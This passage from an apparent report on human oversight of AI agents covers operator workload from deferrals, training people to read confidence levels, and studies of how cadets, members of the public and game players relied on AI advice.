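A deferral rate that is manageable in clear weather can rise in fog and overwhelm the operator. If the rate rises from 10% to 30%, each hour brings the operator two hours of work. Vehicles in the same fog may also need help at the same time. If six stop together and each takes two minutes to help, the last one waits ten minutes. A ground robot can usually wait that long, but an aircraft low on fuel may not be able to. Each vehicle therefore needs a safe action while it waits, and the interface needs a rule for which case comes first.

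Operators may reach their limit sooner than this arithmetic suggests. In research for Naval Special Warfare Command, McGuire and Monarrez observed ScanEagle surveillance drone operators managing several simulated aircraft. The operators missed errors, and aircraft entered uncleared airspace. Even one extra aircraft made their pupils widen, a sign of greater mental effort.

Deferring to the operator improves accuracy only if the operator does better than the agent on the deferred cases. In Zhang and colleagues' income-prediction experiment, people did no better than the agent on those cases.

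### Teaching what each confidence level means

People's reliance on an agent may depend more on what they see it do than on the confidence it states. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's stated confidence influenced whether people believed its answers were correct, but the accuracy they observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers. This is a good reason to train operators with practice cases and tell them after each one whether the agent was right.

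However, a short practice session can give trainees the wrong idea of how reliable each confidence level is. Suppose "highly confident" advice is right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" advice 60%. With 10 practice cases at each level, about one trainee in 12 will see "somewhat confident" advice be right at least as often as "highly confident" advice. With 30 cases at each level, fewer than one in 200 will. Trainers can also choose practice cases that match the long-run rates, and show trainees the agent's full record at each level.

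That record should show the conditions in which testers validated the agent. For example, a classifier's high-confidence answers might have been right in 184 of 200 cases in clear daylight and 11 of 18 in fog, with no tests in snow. An operator who knew only the total, 195 of 218, might expect 89% accuracy in snow too.

Some evidence from medicine supports this approach. Gor and colleagues cite work by Sendak and colleagues in which "model facts" labels with calibration information helped clinicians calibrate their trust. They also cite research in which showing where and why an AI might fail improved reliance more than general explanations of its reasoning did.

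### The West Point study

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were no older than 25 and had attended university. Everyone had five practice trials with feedback, then identified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. On most trials, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

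In the study, "high confidence" meant that an adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and "low confidence" meant that testing and training were still under way. The last two rows of the table cover AI advice on the easier trials.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer, adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
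| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Counted as rejecting the AI's correct answer | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, while the public hardly did. Cadets also followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did, and the difference was still significant after adjusting for factors such as knowledge of AI and accuracy in practice.

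The last row probably overstates how often people rejected good advice. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 easier trials with AI advice that the design would produce. The percentages therefore seem to include trials in which cadets had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer.

Horowitz told Defense One, in *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), that the result suggests training could reduce over-reliance on AI. But the study did not randomly assign anyone to training. The public survey took place in 2022 and the cadet survey in 2025, and the cadets were already much better at the task during practice, with 77% accuracy compared with the public's 52%. Horowitz also said that cadets' training is probably not representative of the wider military.

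### Learning about an agent by reading or practice

In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) assigned people to prepare in different ways for working with a rule-based agent. The sixty participants, nearly all of whom had played video games, flew a simulated surveillance aircraft alongside one flown by the agent. Before four scored rounds, one group read a six-page document about the agent, another had a practice round with it, and a third did neither.

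| Preparation | Average score per round | Quiz on the agent's behavior (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Document | 1,287 | 1.85 |
| Practice round | 1,295 | 1.84 |
| Neither | 1,275 | 1.50 |

Scores were similar, and the quiz differences were not significant. Preparation mainly changed how people used the agent. Both prepared groups were quicker to give it the dangerous job of identifying weapons, which made sense because its aircraft could take more damage. People who read the document took more direct control of it, while those who had practiced were more willing to let it set its own priorities.

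Each method had drawbacks. Eight of the 20 people who read the document said they needed a round or two before they could apply it, and most participants found the agent's decision formulas too complex to use during play. The practice group reported more effort and frustration. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured practice and free experimentation.

Neither study tested a confidence display. The cadets learned how thoroughly an adviser had been tested, but not how likely each answer was to be right. The advice was right or wrong at random regardless of the adviser's testing history, so favoring the well-tested adviser could not make cadets more accurate. The surveillance agent gave no confidence information at all. To find out which training helps operators use confidence scores, researchers would have to give everyone the same display and randomly assign people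 to different training. One group could learn only the definition of each confidence level, another could also see the agent's past record, and a third could practice with feedback. The test should include wrong advice given with high confidence and a condition with an unvalidated agent.
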